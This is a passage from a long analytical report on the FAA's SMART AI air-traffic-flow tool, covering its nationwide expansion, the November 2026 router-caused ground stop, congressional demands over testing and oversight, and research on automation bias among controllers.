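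The FAA doesn't seem to have explained why it didn't wait. It could reasonably argue that people review every recommendation, that airlines can decline a reroute, and that most mistakes would cause only minutes of delay. Bastian, Delta's chief executive, also wanted the agency to expand the tool, citing "early indications" of "massive potential".

But waiting the remaining 40 days would have sacrificed little. Washington would have lost nothing, since SMART would have stayed in use there. The rest of the country would have missed out on some savings, but even at ten times the daily rate reported in the trial, these would have come to 240 hours of flying, spread over nearly two million flights. There was no obvious deadline either. *Feds Begin Leaving The Skies To AI In DC* (Chemello, 2026) reports that when the trial began, officials expected full national implementation only by 2028.

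## The national expansion and the ground stop three days later

On November 10, 2026, the FAA extended SMART from a few regions to the airspace of all 22 en route centers. On November 13, the agency halted departures across the country for nearly five hours because of a fault in its telecommunications network. The evidence suggests that router work in Arkansas, not SMART, caused the fault, but no independent investigator has published a finding.

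### What changed on November 10

SMART already covered the Atlanta, Miami and Jacksonville centers. If it covered Washington Center too, the November announcement added the other 18.

The expansion seems to have changed who receives SMART's recommendations more than it changed the software at the local centers. SMART's specialists still work from a single location near Washington, and neither Ortutay and Funk nor Pope mentions new software or equipment at the centers. The forecasts probably covered the whole country before the expansion, because a flight from Seattle to Washington crosses several other centers' airspace, and ASI had modeled all US airspace before it won the contract.

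The change therefore mostly affected staff. Managers at 18 more centers now have to judge advice from unfamiliar software, and one team has to review recommendations for the whole country. The three Washington airports have more than 2,000 takeoffs and landings a day, while the FAA's 47,000 daily flights involve about 94,000. If reroutes grew in proportion, the trial's 3.6 a day would become about 170. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take about 14 hours of staff time. A small team could manage that on an average day, but storms would concentrate much of the work in a few afternoon hours.

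In its announcement, the FAA didn't explain how it had tested SMART or trained its staff, and it left the schedule unclear. Kavi and Demirjian reported in *F.A.A. to Roll Out New A.I. Tool for Washington Airports* (2026) that the agency expected to deploy the system nationwide by 2028. Either the FAA is two years early, or it regards sending recommendations to all 22 centers as a first stage, with more functions to come. The second seems more likely, since FMDS, which is supposed to supply SMART's data, probably isn't finished.

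### How the network failed

Controllers at an en route center track aircraft by radar and talk to crews by radio, using equipment that may be hundreds of miles away. L3Harris, an FAA contractor, maintains the telecommunications network that carries the signals. By November the company had finished more than 70% of a planned move from copper wire to fiber optic lines, according to *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026).

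The trouble began on October 21, when an L3Harris technician tried and failed to install a router at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. The technician tried again on November 13. Chappell reports that Bedford testified the main fiber line had a fault the technician didn't know about, which made it impossible to configure the router properly. The technician forced the change through anyway. This set off what Bedford called "a cascading event on a backup copper line", and signals flooded the network.

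At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, radar and communications became unstable at 17 of the 22 en route centers. Several approach control facilities had problems too, according to EconoTimes' *FAA Network Instability Disrupts 17 Centers, Prompts Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026). The network was receiving roughly 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, more than its older equipment could handle.

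Bedford told a House subcommittee that Duffy decided on the ground stop, telling the team, "If you're not 100% that it's safe, do what you need to do." Mitchell (2026), in *FAA chief explains cause of chaos that hobbled U.S. air traffic*, reports that officials didn't yet know the cause, only that the system was overloaded and that lives would be at risk if it failed. The stop couldn't help aircraft already flying. Mitchell's newspaper, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, reported that controllers landed 3,500 planes during the outage.

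The FAA's early findings pointed to El Dorado and a radar site in Amarillo, Texas. Hanson reports that the network stabilized once L3Harris blocked both. Flights resumed at 8:15 p.m., four and three-quarter hours after the trouble began. It was the longest nationwide ground stop since September 11, 2001.

The FAA counted about 12,462 canceled flights that day, 9,082 of them by major airlines, and said that the ground stop didn't directly cause all of them. House Democrats wrote in a letter that an estimated 1.5 million passengers had their flights canceled, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US lawmakers raise alarm at national use of FAA AI aviation tool*. US airlines carry about 96 passengers per departure on average, so 12,462 flights would carry about 1.2 million. The higher estimate makes sense if it includes cancellations on the following days. Airlines canceled about 18,000 flights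 from November 13 through 16, according to Inquisitr's *FAA chief Bryan Bedford says botched router install caused nationwide ground stop* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of agency reports. At the same average, those flights would carry about 1.7 million passengers.

### Four explanations of the fault

The organizations involved agree that a flood of messages overwhelmed the network, but they explain it differently.

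| Who | Explanation |
|---|---|
| L3Harris (November 30) | Two types of router were incompatible, and a recent switch from copper to fiber made this worse |
| Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owns the router's maker, Juniper | The router worked as the installer had configured it |
| Bedford (December 1) | The fiber line had a fault, and the technician forced the installation through |
| Duffy (December 2) | L3Harris configured the router wrongly and didn't monitor the network well enough |

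All four could be largely right. A faulty line and a mismatch between routers could each have made the installation fragile, a forced configuration could have started the flood, and poor monitoring could have let it continue for hours. The parties mainly disagree about who should have prevented it. L3Harris says it has asked the router manufacturer, which it didn't name, for a software change. Hewlett Packard Enterprise says nobody has asked it for one, according to Inquisitr.

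Officials also said that L3Harris had installed the same device at least 68 times before without problems. That record is still consistent with a failure rate of up to just over 4%, since the upper limit after an unbroken run of successes is about three divided by the number of successes. The record may not have been entirely clean, as Inquisitr also reports that a router installed in Texas had malfunctioned a few weeks earlier.

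Duffy conceded at a Senate hearing that the FAA should have supervised L3Harris far better. Shortly afterward, his department asked its inspector general to investigate the company's testing, installation work and network monitoring, ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026) reports. L3Harris said it welcomed the investigation. EconoTimes' *L3Harris Says Router Incompatibility Triggered FAA Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) reports that an unnamed person familiar with the inquiry into the outage had told The Washington Post that the inquiry hadn't reached a final conclusion about the cause.

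### The evidence on whether SMART was involved

Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said on the day of the stop that nothing indicated a link to SMART, and the leaders of the Transportation Department and the FAA repeated this on Saturday, Ortutay and Funk report. ASI denied that SMART, any of its other products or "our integration with FAA and ATC" had caused the stop.

These denials are weak evidence on their own. Mullin spoke before anyone had explained the failure, and Duffy, Bedford and ASI all had reason to protect a project they had just expanded. ASI's denial is the most useful because it covers both its software and the software's connections to the FAA's systems.

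The way the outage ended is better evidence that SMART didn't cause it. Blocking a radio site in Arkansas and a radar site in Texas stopped the flood, which shouldn't have worked if SMART had been producing it. There also seem to be no reports that the FAA switched SMART off to restore the network.

L3Harris also had a strong motive to point to another cause. Secretary Duffy had publicly blamed it for reacting too slowly, and the company was willing to contradict him, disputing the claim that it had withheld network test logs. Yet its explanation was a problem with routers on a network it maintains. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which also had a reputation to protect, pointed to the installer.

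It is less clear how SMART connects to the network that failed, because the FAA hasn't published a diagram. SMART is cloud-based and uses aircraft positions, some of which come from radars that send data over the FAA's network. Data would therefore flow mainly from the network to SMART, and a network failure could easily deprive SMART of data. SMART could disrupt the network only if it sent or requested a lot of data over the same lines.

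SMART could then have contributed only indirectly, if the expansion had added traffic to lines that were already close to their limit and left the network less room to absorb the flood. Nothing published suggests this happened. An investigator could check by comparing the load on the affected lines before and after November 10.

Nobody independent seems to have made that check. The inspector general's investigation is about L3Harris, so it may never cover SMART. Congress heard only from the officials responsible. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Examining the Delivery of the Brand-New Air Traffic Control System (BNATCS)* lists Bedford as the only witness on December 1, and the Senate Commerce Committee's *Preventing the Next Ground Stop* lists only Duffy on December 2. Still, only a surprising finding would overturn the current explanation.

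### Why three days is weak evidence

It was reasonable to ask on the evening of November 13 whether SMART was involved, because changes to complex systems often cause outages, and the router installation was itself a change. But the FAA was changing many things that autumn. If it made one widely reported change every two weeks, an outage on a random day would have about a one-in-five chance of falling within three days after one, even if the two were unrelated.

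Outages like this also happened before SMART existed. In September 2025, telecommunications failures stopped flights at Dallas's two main airports for about five hours. The FAA said L3Harris had failed to ensure the backups worked, according to CBS News' *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop*. In 2023, contract workers deleted critical files, which shut down departures nationwide. In 2009, a technician from Harris, one of the two companies that later formed L3Harris, misconfigured a router and delayed 820 flights, Hanson reports.

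The router work fits the failure much more closely than the SMART expansion does. It took place on the day of the failure, at one of the two sites that officials identified as the source of the flood, and the first failed attempt at it came 20 days before SMART expanded nationwide.

### What would happen if SMART failed

On a clear day, few people outside the FAA would notice if SMART went down. Traffic managers would go back to the methods they used before, and flights would keep their existing routes and miss out on some shorter ones.

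An outage during a storm could be harder to handle. Suppose managers have relied on SMART's forecast to keep open a gap that they would once have closed, and 30 flights are due to use it over the next two hours. If the forecast stops updating, managers have to trust the last version or close the gap. If they close it, they must find new routes by hand for all 30 flights, including some already in the air with fuel for the shorter path. Controllers could still keep the aircraft apart, but they would be busy and some flights would divert. The more the FAA relies on SMART to use airspace it once kept closed, the more disruption an outage will cause.

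Wrong data could do more harm than an outage because people may not notice it. Suppose a sector can take 18 aircraft in a 15-minute slot, and 17 are on their way. A broken feed omits five, so SMART counts 12 and recommends sending six more. The forecast shows 18 aircraft, but 23 arrive. The controller can see them all on radar and has to slow some down or ask neighboring sectors to hold them. The likely result is delay, with some added risk because one person is handling too much traffic.

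A local manager might catch the mistake by checking the FAA's older traffic-flow system, but only if that system still has the five missing flights. If both systems use the same broken feed, both will show 12. Human review is therefore better protection against errors in SMART's calculations than against errors in shared data. The software could check how old each feed is and stop making recommendations that depend on stale data. The FAA hasn't said whether SMART does this.

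Mike O'Donnell, a former senior FAA official who now works as a safety consultant, told Ortutay and Funk that the agency needs a way to verify that SMART isn't giving controllers wrong information. He expects it to take "a while" before the software is proven. The trial can't settle this. Even if all 180 reroutes went smoothly, which the FAA hasn't said, up to one reroute in 60 could still have a problem, by the same rule of thumb as for the routers. At the 170 reroutes a day estimated above, that could be nearly three problems a day, though most would probably be minor.

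The FAA found no sign of a cyberattack on November 13, but SMART gives attackers another target. Knocking it offline would have the same effect as any other outage. Altering its data would be subtler, since an attacker could make a crowded sector look empty or send flights on needlessly long routes. Neither attack would let someone steer an aircraft. According to the Ars Technica report quoted by Slashdot, the FAA says that SMART cannot "take over control of an aircraft", and any new route still has to go through managers, a dispatcher, a controller and a crew.

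An attacker who could get from SMART into the FAA's other systems would be much more dangerous. The risk depends on whether SMART can only receive data from those systems or can also send them commands and files, which the FAA hasn't disclosed. There may be good security reasons to withhold the details, but an outside auditor could examine them in confidence.

Uncertainty about an attack could also disrupt air traffic. The FAA stopped traffic on November 13 "out of an abundance of caution", according to the agency's *Nationwide Ground Stop*, while it was still trying to understand what was wrong. If officials suspected that someone had tampered with SMART but were sure the attacker hadn't reached radar or communications, they could switch SMART off and let flights continue. Without that certainty, they might order another national stop.

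### The fallback

The FAA says SMART works alongside its existing systems, which implies that managers would fall back on the tools they already had, including ground delay programs and ground stops. That is probably adequate for now, because most centers managed traffic without SMART until November 10.

The FAA doesn't seem to have described a backup for the SMART center itself or a procedure for switching the tool off during a storm. On November 24, House Democrats asked the agency to explain by November 30 what redundancies would protect air traffic operations during a SMART outage. The FAA declined to comment publicly and said it would reply to them directly, The Jerusalem Post reports.

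The fallback may get weaker as modernization continues. Managers can currently compare SMART's forecasts with those of TFMS, which ASI didn't build, but ASI is also building FMDS, the replacement for TFMS. If SMART and FMDS share data and code, one mistake could affect both. The second full site that the FAA planned for FMDS would help if a building lost power, but not if both sites ran the same faulty software.

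Backups also need testing. In Dallas in 2025, the redundant equipment didn't work as intended, and in November 2026 the flood started on a backup copper line. The FAA could test SMART's fallback cheaply by switching the tool off at an announced time, first on a quiet day and later on a busy one, to see how well managers cope and how much they have come to depend on it.

### SMART since the ground stop

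As of early December 2026, the FAA doesn't appear to have paused SMART or announced any change in how it uses the tool. The changes it has reported are to the network. According to Hanson, it switched off the function involved in the flooding on more than 60 other Juniper routers and stopped installing new ones. The administration raised its request for air traffic control funding from $30 billion to $50 billion within days of the stop.

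The FAA hasn't said whether SMART helped with the recovery. Bedford's early plans reportedly included using it to reschedule flights canceled for bad weather, and thousands of displaced flights would have been a demanding test of that ability.

SMART came up again at the House hearing on December 1. Hank Johnson, a Georgia Democrat, said the FAA should test new technologies to make sure they work as intended, and worried that "we are beginning to confuse speed with progress". Mitchell's account doesn't include any commitment from Bedford to change how the agency uses SMART.

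## The dispute in Congress over testing, training and oversight

House Democrats began questioning how quickly the FAA was introducing SMART two months before Johnson raised the issue at the December hearing. In October, one group asked the FAA to pause the tool, and another asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, to examine it. After the national expansion, 24 House Democrats wrote again. They mostly want to know whether the FAA followed existing rules, so the agency could answer many of their questions by releasing a document.

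| Date in 2026 | From | To | Request | Reply due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 9 | More than two dozen lawmakers | Duffy and Bedford | Pause SMART and answer 18 questions | October 19 |
| October 13 | 23 Democrats on the House transportation committee | GAO | Audit SMART and the way the FAA is introducing it | None reported |
| November 24 | 24 House Democrats | FAA | Show how the FAA validated SMART and what happens if it fails | November 30 |

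### The letter asking for a pause

Six House Democrats led the October 9 letter, according to Representative Ocasio-Cortez's press release, *Ocasio-Cortez, McClain Delaney, Beyer, Mfume, Subramanyam, and Elfreth Lead Calls to Pause* (2026). Five of the six represent Maryland or Virginia, where the three airports in the trial are located. Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland was among the other signatories, Shepardson reported in *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool* (2026).

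Don Beyer of Virginia signed the letter even though Bedford had already tried to reassure him. A week before the letter's date, Graham (2026) reported in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* that "a good conversation" with Bedford had eased some of Beyer's worries.

The lawmakers wrote that they had seen no safety evaluation or test reports and knew of no effort to train staff. Their letter, which Representative Ocasio-Cortez (2026) published, contains 18 questions. The lawmakers asked which AI models SMART uses, how the FAA checked their accuracy, and how the tool performs in severe weather, with degraded data or during an outage. They asked whom the FAA had consulted, naming the controllers' union, airlines and airport authorities. They also asked what the 90-day evaluation would measure, who would carry it out and who would oversee SMART independently.

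The lawmakers asked whether the FAA records each recommendation and what staff did with it, for example in the log that traffic managers keep. If it does, the agency could easily work out how often staff refuse recommendations, a figure it hasn't published. They also asked whether staff can override a recommendation after the managers at their facility have accepted it. A controller can always decline to send an aircraft somewhere unsafe, but it is less clear what a controller can do about a reroute that is safe but looks like a bad idea.

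*Lawmakers Seek Pause on FAA AI Tool* (Ryan, 2026) reported that April McClain Delaney of Maryland also wants the FAA to explain "who is accountable when something goes wrong". The Transportation Department says FAA staff keep the authority to decide whether to act on a recommendation. That suggests the staff would be accountable, which they may not like. If a local manager accepts a reroute based on a bad forecast and a sector gets too many aircraft, the manager made the decision, although ASI built the software and FAA specialists had already approved its advice.

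Ten days, including a holiday weekend, was too little time to answer all 18 questions properly. But several only required the FAA to say whether a particular document existed and, if so, to provide a copy. If the agency had followed its usual steps before September 21, it would already have had those documents.

### What the FAA's own rules require

The lawmakers asked about two of the FAA's internal procedures. One, Safety Risk Management, is how the agency examines a change to air traffic operations before making it. Typically, a panel of people who know the work describes the change and lists what could go wrong. It then rates each hazard by how severe the result could be and how likely it is. The FAA must reduce a high risk before making the change. It can accept a medium risk but must keep monitoring it. Officials sign a document that records all this.

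For SMART, one hazard would be that the software misses some flights and managers then send a sector more aircraft than its controller can handle. The panel would list the existing protections, such as the controller's radar and the warnings from the older traffic-flow system. It would then have to choose the worst credible outcome. If the panel thought an overloaded controller might let two aircraft get too close, but that the chance was remote, it would probably rate the hazard as medium. The FAA could then start using SMART, but it would have to track how often sectors received more traffic than forecast.

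The agency may instead have concluded that SMART creates no new hazard because it only gives advice. It could then write a much shorter document, but it would still have to explain its reasoning. An assessment made for three airports also wouldn't automatically cover the whole country.

The signed document would also help with the dispute over consultation. These documents normally list the participants, so it should show whether the panel included traffic managers or anyone from the union.

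Under the FAA's purchasing rules, the In-Service Decision is the agency's formal acceptance of a new system for operational use, after checking that things like training, maintenance, security and backup procedures are ready. The lawmakers asked whether the FAA made this decision before September 21, which official made it and on what basis. They also asked whether the Transportation Department's leaders had directed or approved the launch date, and whether anyone had waived or shortened a review to meet it.

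The FAA could reasonably reply that the decision wasn't due while SMART was limited to Washington. It usually tries a new system at one or a few sites before formally accepting it for the rest, and an FAA official had called the first stage of SMART "operational validation". But if the three airports were the test site, the FAA should have made the decision by November 10, when it extended SMART to every en route center. It could still argue that the whole country is in a validation stage until full use begins in 2028, but that would require a very broad definition of a test site.

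### Is SMART "high-impact" AI?

The White House's Office of Management and Budget sets rules for how federal agencies use AI. Its April 2025 memorandum M-25-21 has stricter requirements for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as people's safety or critical infrastructure. The memorandum lists uses that agencies must presume are high-impact, including "traffic control systems and other systems controlling physical transit", which the lawmakers quoted.

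If SMART is high-impact, the department had to test it before deployment, write an assessment of its effects, have that assessment independently reviewed, and train the people who use the tool. Agencies had a year to adopt these practices, so the rules applied well before SMART started.

It is debatable whether the quoted words cover SMART. In ordinary English they probably do, because SMART's recommendations go through the Air Traffic Control System Command Center and change the routes that aircraft fly. But the phrase "other systems controlling physical transit" seems meant for systems that control movement themselves, such as railway signals. SMART doesn't do that, because a manager has to accept its advice and a controller has to clear the aircraft onto the new route. Ryan reports that the FAA has also said SMART doesn't feed information directly into the air traffic control system.

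The entry also belongs to a list about the safety-critical functions of infrastructure. The FAA could argue that flow management is about delay, and it mostly is, but it also protects safety indirectly by keeping controllers from getting more aircraft than they can handle.

The FAA's most common defense, that people make the decisions, is weaker here than it looks, because AI can be "a principal basis" for a decision that a person makes. When facilities in the Atlanta area accepted 50 of SMART's 58 recommendations on November 4, the recommendation was presumably the main reason for most of those reroutes. The agency has a better argument that the effect is small, since a bad reroute normally adds some minutes and some fuel use to a flight, and controllers still keep the aircraft apart.

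SMART probably falls within the presumption, though the FAA would have a respectable case for an exception. The department has to make that case in writing, so the lawmakers asked for either the records of the required practices or the written determination that SMART isn't high-impact or doesn't need to follow one of those practices. The department could avoid producing either only by arguing that the list never covered SMART.

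The memorandum also allows agencies to skip some of these steps for pilot projects of limited scale and duration. The Washington trial might well have qualified in September, but a system covering all 22 en route centers seems very unlikely to.

### The request for an audit

*Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA's new AI-driven air traffic tool* (Johnsson, 2026) reports that 23 Democrats on the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee sent the letter to Orice Brown, GAO's acting head. They asked for a review of both the software and the FAA's strategy for introducing it to frontline workers. They were worried about false output and interference with controllers' decisions.

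An audit is a milder request than a pause because SMART would stay in use while GAO examined it. An audit could also reveal more than a letter could. GAO's auditors, who have no stake in whether SMART succeeds, can read internal documents that the FAA might have good reasons not to publish, such as descriptions of how SMART connects to other systems. They can also interview the specialists who screen the recommendations and compare their accounts with the records.

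GAO doesn't appear to have announced whether it will do the audit. It generally gives requests from the senior minority member of a committee the same priority as those from the chair, so being in the minority shouldn't have hurt the Democrats' chances. GAO reviews often take about a year, and the FAA expanded SMART nationwide four weeks after the request, so even a prompt audit would have come too late to inform that decision. An audit could still be finished before the end of 2028, when the FAA expects SMART to be in full use.

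### What frontline staff knew, and when

In the October 9 letter, the lawmakers cited "several sources", whom they didn't name, as saying that frontline safety workers had heard about the rollout "mere days in advance or not at all". Four days later, the Democrats on the transportation committee told GAO in a letter that the frontline workforce "apparently had little to no input" into SMART's development and had received limited training and information, Ortutay and Funk report. The same people may well have informed both letters, so the second only weakly confirms the first.

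The claim probably means that nobody had told staff exactly when SMART would start at their facility or what they should do with its recommendations. They must have already heard of SMART, because news of the project came out in April and by June the FAA had publicly said that it would start in the fall.

How much this matters depends on which workers had no notice. To a controller, a SMART reroute may look like any other change to a flight plan, which controllers already handle. But a traffic manager has to decide whether to accept the reroute, which requires knowing what data SMART uses, how uncertain its forecasts are and which local problems it can't detect. For example, a manager who doesn't know whether SMART has the latest staffing figures can't tell whether it has accounted for two sectors that a supervisor has just merged. An hour of training for each manager who receives the recommendations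 might therefore achieve more than a day for every controller.

The airlines' experience makes the claim more believable. Three days before the launch, after months of regular meetings with the FAA, they still didn't know whether their own staff needed training. The FAA hadn't settled this with the airlines, so it could easily have left its own facilities uninformed too. But the trial began with a small group of specialists at the Command Center, and the FAA may have trained them thoroughly and seen no need to brief everyone else.

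The agency could settle much of this by publishing a list of who received training, when, and for how long. It doesn't seem to have done so for either the Washington trial or the national expansion.

The claim about retaliation is more serious, but there is less public evidence for it. In their November 24 letter, House Democrats mentioned reports that the FAA may have retaliated against staff who warned that such a fast rollout might be unsafe. Neither The Jerusalem Post nor Ryan identifies those reports or gives a name, a facility or an example of retaliation. The FAA declined to comment on the letter.

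Federal law protects employees who report a substantial danger to public safety. An investigator would need to establish what an employee reported, who knew about it, and whether a manager punished the employee for it. Those facts are usually in emails and personnel files, so outsiders can't judge the claim yet. The claim deserves an investigation even if SMART turns out to be safe, because the FAA relies on its staff to report bad recommendations, and people who expect punishment will report fewer of them.

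### The union and individual controllers

Nick Daniels, president of the National Air Traffic Controllers Association (NATCA), told a House subcommittee that the union represents nearly 20,000 workers, including controllers and traffic management coordinators (*Written Testimony of Nick Daniels*, 2025). Its members therefore include both the people who judge SMART's recommendations and the people who handle the resulting traffic.

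NATCA's known position dates from April, before the FAA chose ASI. Daniels then called the union a partner in the project but urged skepticism. "Humans will separate airplanes," he said. AVweb's *FAA SMART Airspace Tool Could Demo In September* repeated the remark in June.

The word "partner" is hard to reconcile with the lawmakers' claim that frontline staff had little or no input. Both could be true if the FAA talked to the union's leaders but not to the people working in the facilities. The FAA could also have consulted NATCA about the general idea in the spring, then moved too fast after the June award for anyone to comment on the finished product. The lawmakers asked the agency whether it had met its bargaining obligations and when it notified the union, and the dates would show which explanation is right.

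NATCA doesn't seem to have publicly supported or opposed the pause, or to have commented on the retaliation claim. Its silence may mean that it is satisfied with how SMART works, or that it prefers to raise problems privately with an agency it also has to deal with on staffing and working conditions.

The union's leaders may not speak for all of its members. On September 4, just over two weeks before SMART started, *Hundreds of air traffic controllers come out against FAA and NATCA* (Giaritelli, 2026) reported that more than 400 people identifying themselves as FAA controllers had criticized both the FAA and the union and warned that the aviation system was at a breaking point. If all of them were certified controllers, they made up about 4% of the total, and people with complaints were more likely to come forward. Their warning is evidence of strained relations at the FAA, but not about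 SMART, which none of them could have used in operations yet. Few if any controllers or traffic managers seem to have described using SMART on the record since then.

### The FAA's case

The FAA and the Transportation Department mainly argue that SMART is not dangerous because it only gives advice. Shepardson reports that on October 13, as news of the pause letter spread, Duffy called SMART essentially "dumb AI" and said controllers "will always control the airspace".

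According to the FAA fact sheet, SMART finds problems "while there is still time and room" to deal with them and lets air travel grow within existing airspace. Bedford told Reuters that the tool would be "transformational" because people make better decisions with better tools.

On testing, supporters can point to the airlines' experience with ASI's software, the limited start around Washington, and the time and fuel that the FAA says the reroutes saved.

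This is a good argument against the idea that SMART puts passengers in immediate danger, and against some of the lawmakers' loosest language. Ocasio-Cortez said the FAA had launched a tool "to help control air traffic", which makes SMART sound much closer to directing aircraft than it is. If a pause required showing that SMART was likely to cause a collision, the lawmakers' case would fall far short.

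The argument that SMART is only advisory is much weaker as a reply to lawmakers' questions, because it doesn't show that anyone tested the tool's forecasts or trained its users. The claim of a gradual start has also become harder to support. On October 13, the FAA still planned to expand SMART gradually to other parts of the country, but it announced national use 28 days later.

Duffy's description of SMART as "dumb AI" is also in some tension with Bedford's "transformational". They could both be right, since a simple tool can change how an organization works, but SMART can transform air traffic only if managers act on many of its recommendations. The more they do, the more its errors matter and the stronger the argument for treating it as high-impact. Managers used it rarely in the first 50 days, and at that level of use it is fairly harmless but won't transform much.

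The FAA would also have lost little by pausing SMART in October. At the rate the agency reported for that period, 30 days without SMART would have added about 18 hours of flying time in total across the flights it would have rerouted. The FAA could have used the time to release its safety documents and brief its facilities. Its best reason to refuse was probably that a pause would have stopped it from collecting data on SMART's performance, but it could have kept collecting data by letting the software make forecasts without sending them to anyone.

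### The November letter and the missing answers

By November 24 the lawmakers had moved from asking about a local trial to objecting to a national system, and the campaigns for an audit and for a pause had effectively merged. Rick Larsen of Washington State, the senior Democrat on the transportation committee, led the new letter. The other signatories included Ocasio-Cortez, McClain Delaney and André Carson, the senior Democrat on the committee's aviation subcommittee, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service.

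The Jerusalem Post reports that the signatories objected to the "sudden expansion of a largely untested system". They asked what data the FAA had used to validate SMART and how it would keep air traffic control running if the tool failed. They also warned that the agency's secrecy would further damage public confidence after the ground stop.

"Largely untested" is an overstatement, because ASI's airline customers had used similar software for years and the FAA had 50 days of its own experience. The lawmakers' claim that they had yet to receive "any substantive information" showing that the FAA had properly validated the system was better supported. It shows what the FAA had told them, but not what tests it had done. It also means that five weeks after the October 19 deadline, the FAA either hadn't replied or had sent a reply that they thought didn't answer the main question.

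The November 30 deadline gave the FAA three working days because of Thanksgiving. The agency said it would respond directly to the lawmakers. As of early December 2026, neither side appears to have published a reply to either letter, though the FAA may have answered privately. Some caution would be understandable, since details of SMART's connections could help an attacker and ASI will want to protect its code. The FAA could still give the date of an In-Service Decision or the name of the official who made it.

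### What changes in January 2027

In the October article on the GAO request, Johnsson expected SMART to face more scrutiny if Democrats won the House. They won both chambers in November and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects the new Congress to hold hearings and issue subpoenas on AI.

As the minority, House Democrats can write to the FAA but can't make it answer. The majority chooses the committee chairs, who can call hearings, pick most of the witnesses and issue subpoenas for documents. Larsen is the most likely next chair of the transportation committee. As chair, he could demand the signed safety assessment, the In-Service Decision and the department's determination under M-25-21. He could also invite people who haven't yet spoken publicly to Congress about SMART, such as ASI's engineers and the traffic managers who receive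 its recommendations. Managers who fear retaliation could speak to the committee's staff in private.

Congress also controls funding. The administration wants $50 billion for air traffic control, and lawmakers could make part of it depend on an independent evaluation of SMART. That may be more effective than a subpoena, which can take months to enforce if the department resists.

House Democrats still won't be able to switch SMART off by themselves. A law ordering a pause would have to pass the Senate too, and the president could veto it. The new Congress won't meet until about eight weeks after the national expansion. By then, the 90 days Bedford originally set aside for testing will have ended, and managers across the country will have had time to get used to the tool.

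## Whether human decisions are a sufficient safeguard

The official case for SMART's safety depends on people. Duffy has called the tool essentially "dumb AI" and stressed that controllers remain in charge, The Jerusalem Post reports. "AI is a tool, but we do not replace humans," he said in CBS News' *Transportation Secretary Duffy on concerns of AI replacing air traffic controllers*. Buckendorf, ASI's chief executive, told NPR in October that the AI does the math but that the people using it "are the decider", according to Ortutay and Funk. Put together, the argument is:

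- SMART only makes recommendations.
- FAA staff can turn down a bad recommendation at several points, and the airline can decline a reroute.
- Controllers keep aircraft apart whatever route they are on.
- A bad recommendation therefore costs time and fuel but doesn't endanger lives.

The argument that human decisions are a sufficient safeguard is a good one for a single flight. If SMART recommends a poor route from Tampa to Dallas and nobody notices, the passengers arrive late. The argument is weaker when one wrong forecast affects dozens of flights, because the people who could refuse SMART's recommendations may all be relying on that forecast, and controllers must deal with the result. It also leaves out problems that SMART fails to detect, since managers then receive no recommendation to accept or refuse.

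### Following bad advice

The lawmakers who asked for a pause in October wrote that people tend to rely too much on automated recommendations, particularly when overworked. Their letter, published by Representative Ocasio-Cortez, cites Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments on how people use automated aids.

Automation bias leads to omission errors, in which someone overlooks a problem because the software didn't flag it, and commission errors, in which someone follows the software's wrong advice. Parasuraman and Manzey found that both experts and beginners make these errors, whether alone or in teams, and that training and instructions don't prevent them. They also found that people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention. That is worrying for SMART, because traffic managers are busiest during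 storms, when its advice affects the most flights. Training is still worthwhile because it can teach managers what information the software lacks, but the FAA shouldn't expect it to solve the problem.

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced controllers with an aid that detected conflicts between aircraft. The simulation was of "free flight", a proposed system in which pilots would share more of the decisions about their routes. When the aid was reliable, the controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload. In a second experiment the aid was inaccurate, and controllers were worse at detecting one particular conflict with the aid than without it. So a tool that usually helps can make its users worse at noticing the cases it gets wrong.

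*Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) reports an older experiment that is closer to SMART's work. In it, 30 airline pilots rerouted flights around bad weather. Ten sketched routes on a map while the computer worked out the fuel and times. Another ten could also ask the computer for the shortest route within limits they set on turbulence and rain. The last ten had all of these tools, and the computer also suggested a route as soon as it detected a problem.

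Each pilot worked through four cases. In one, the computer's suggestion was deliberately poor because the software "treated forecasts as reality". Layton and colleagues wanted to know whether pilots who received an automatic suggestion would accept it, forgetting that forecasts can be wrong.

Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, describe tests with 30 pilots and 27 airline dispatchers. They use "brittleness" to mean software's tendency to fail in situations its designers didn't foresee, and say the typical "safety valve" is to keep a person "in the loop". They found that this safeguard works less well when the computer makes its suggestion early, because the suggestion influences how people assess the situation and judge the alternatives.

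One pilot in the 1994 experiment was sketching his own detour south of a storm when he reasoned that the storm might move farther south than forecast, so he left more room. Someone who starts with a finished route has less reason to consider that possibility. SMART's local managers receive a finished recommendation that two other groups have already approved, which is probably the hardest kind to question.

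### Refusing good advice

People also turn down advice they should accept. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes an experiment that Westin ran with Brian Hilburn and Clark Borst. Sixteen controllers from Shannon in Ireland handled simulated traffic, and each unknowingly solved the same conflict between aircraft four times. Later the simulator presented a solution to that conflict as if it were the computer's advice. Sometimes it was the controller's own earlier solution, disguised so they wouldn't recognize it, and sometimes it was a colleague's different but safe one.

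Controllers accepted their own solutions more often and more quickly than their colleagues'. But they still rejected about a quarter of their own.

Westin found little evidence that controllers distrust computers. In a follow-up, five experienced controllers received advice that supposedly came from either a person or a machine. They slightly preferred the human adviser in questionnaires, but their decisions did not show this preference. Some of the rejections may instead have been ordinary variation between two acceptable answers. An analysis of the repeated conflicts found that controllers were consistent in their general approach, such as whether to send an aircraft in front of another or behind it, but varied in the direction of the turn and the exact heading.

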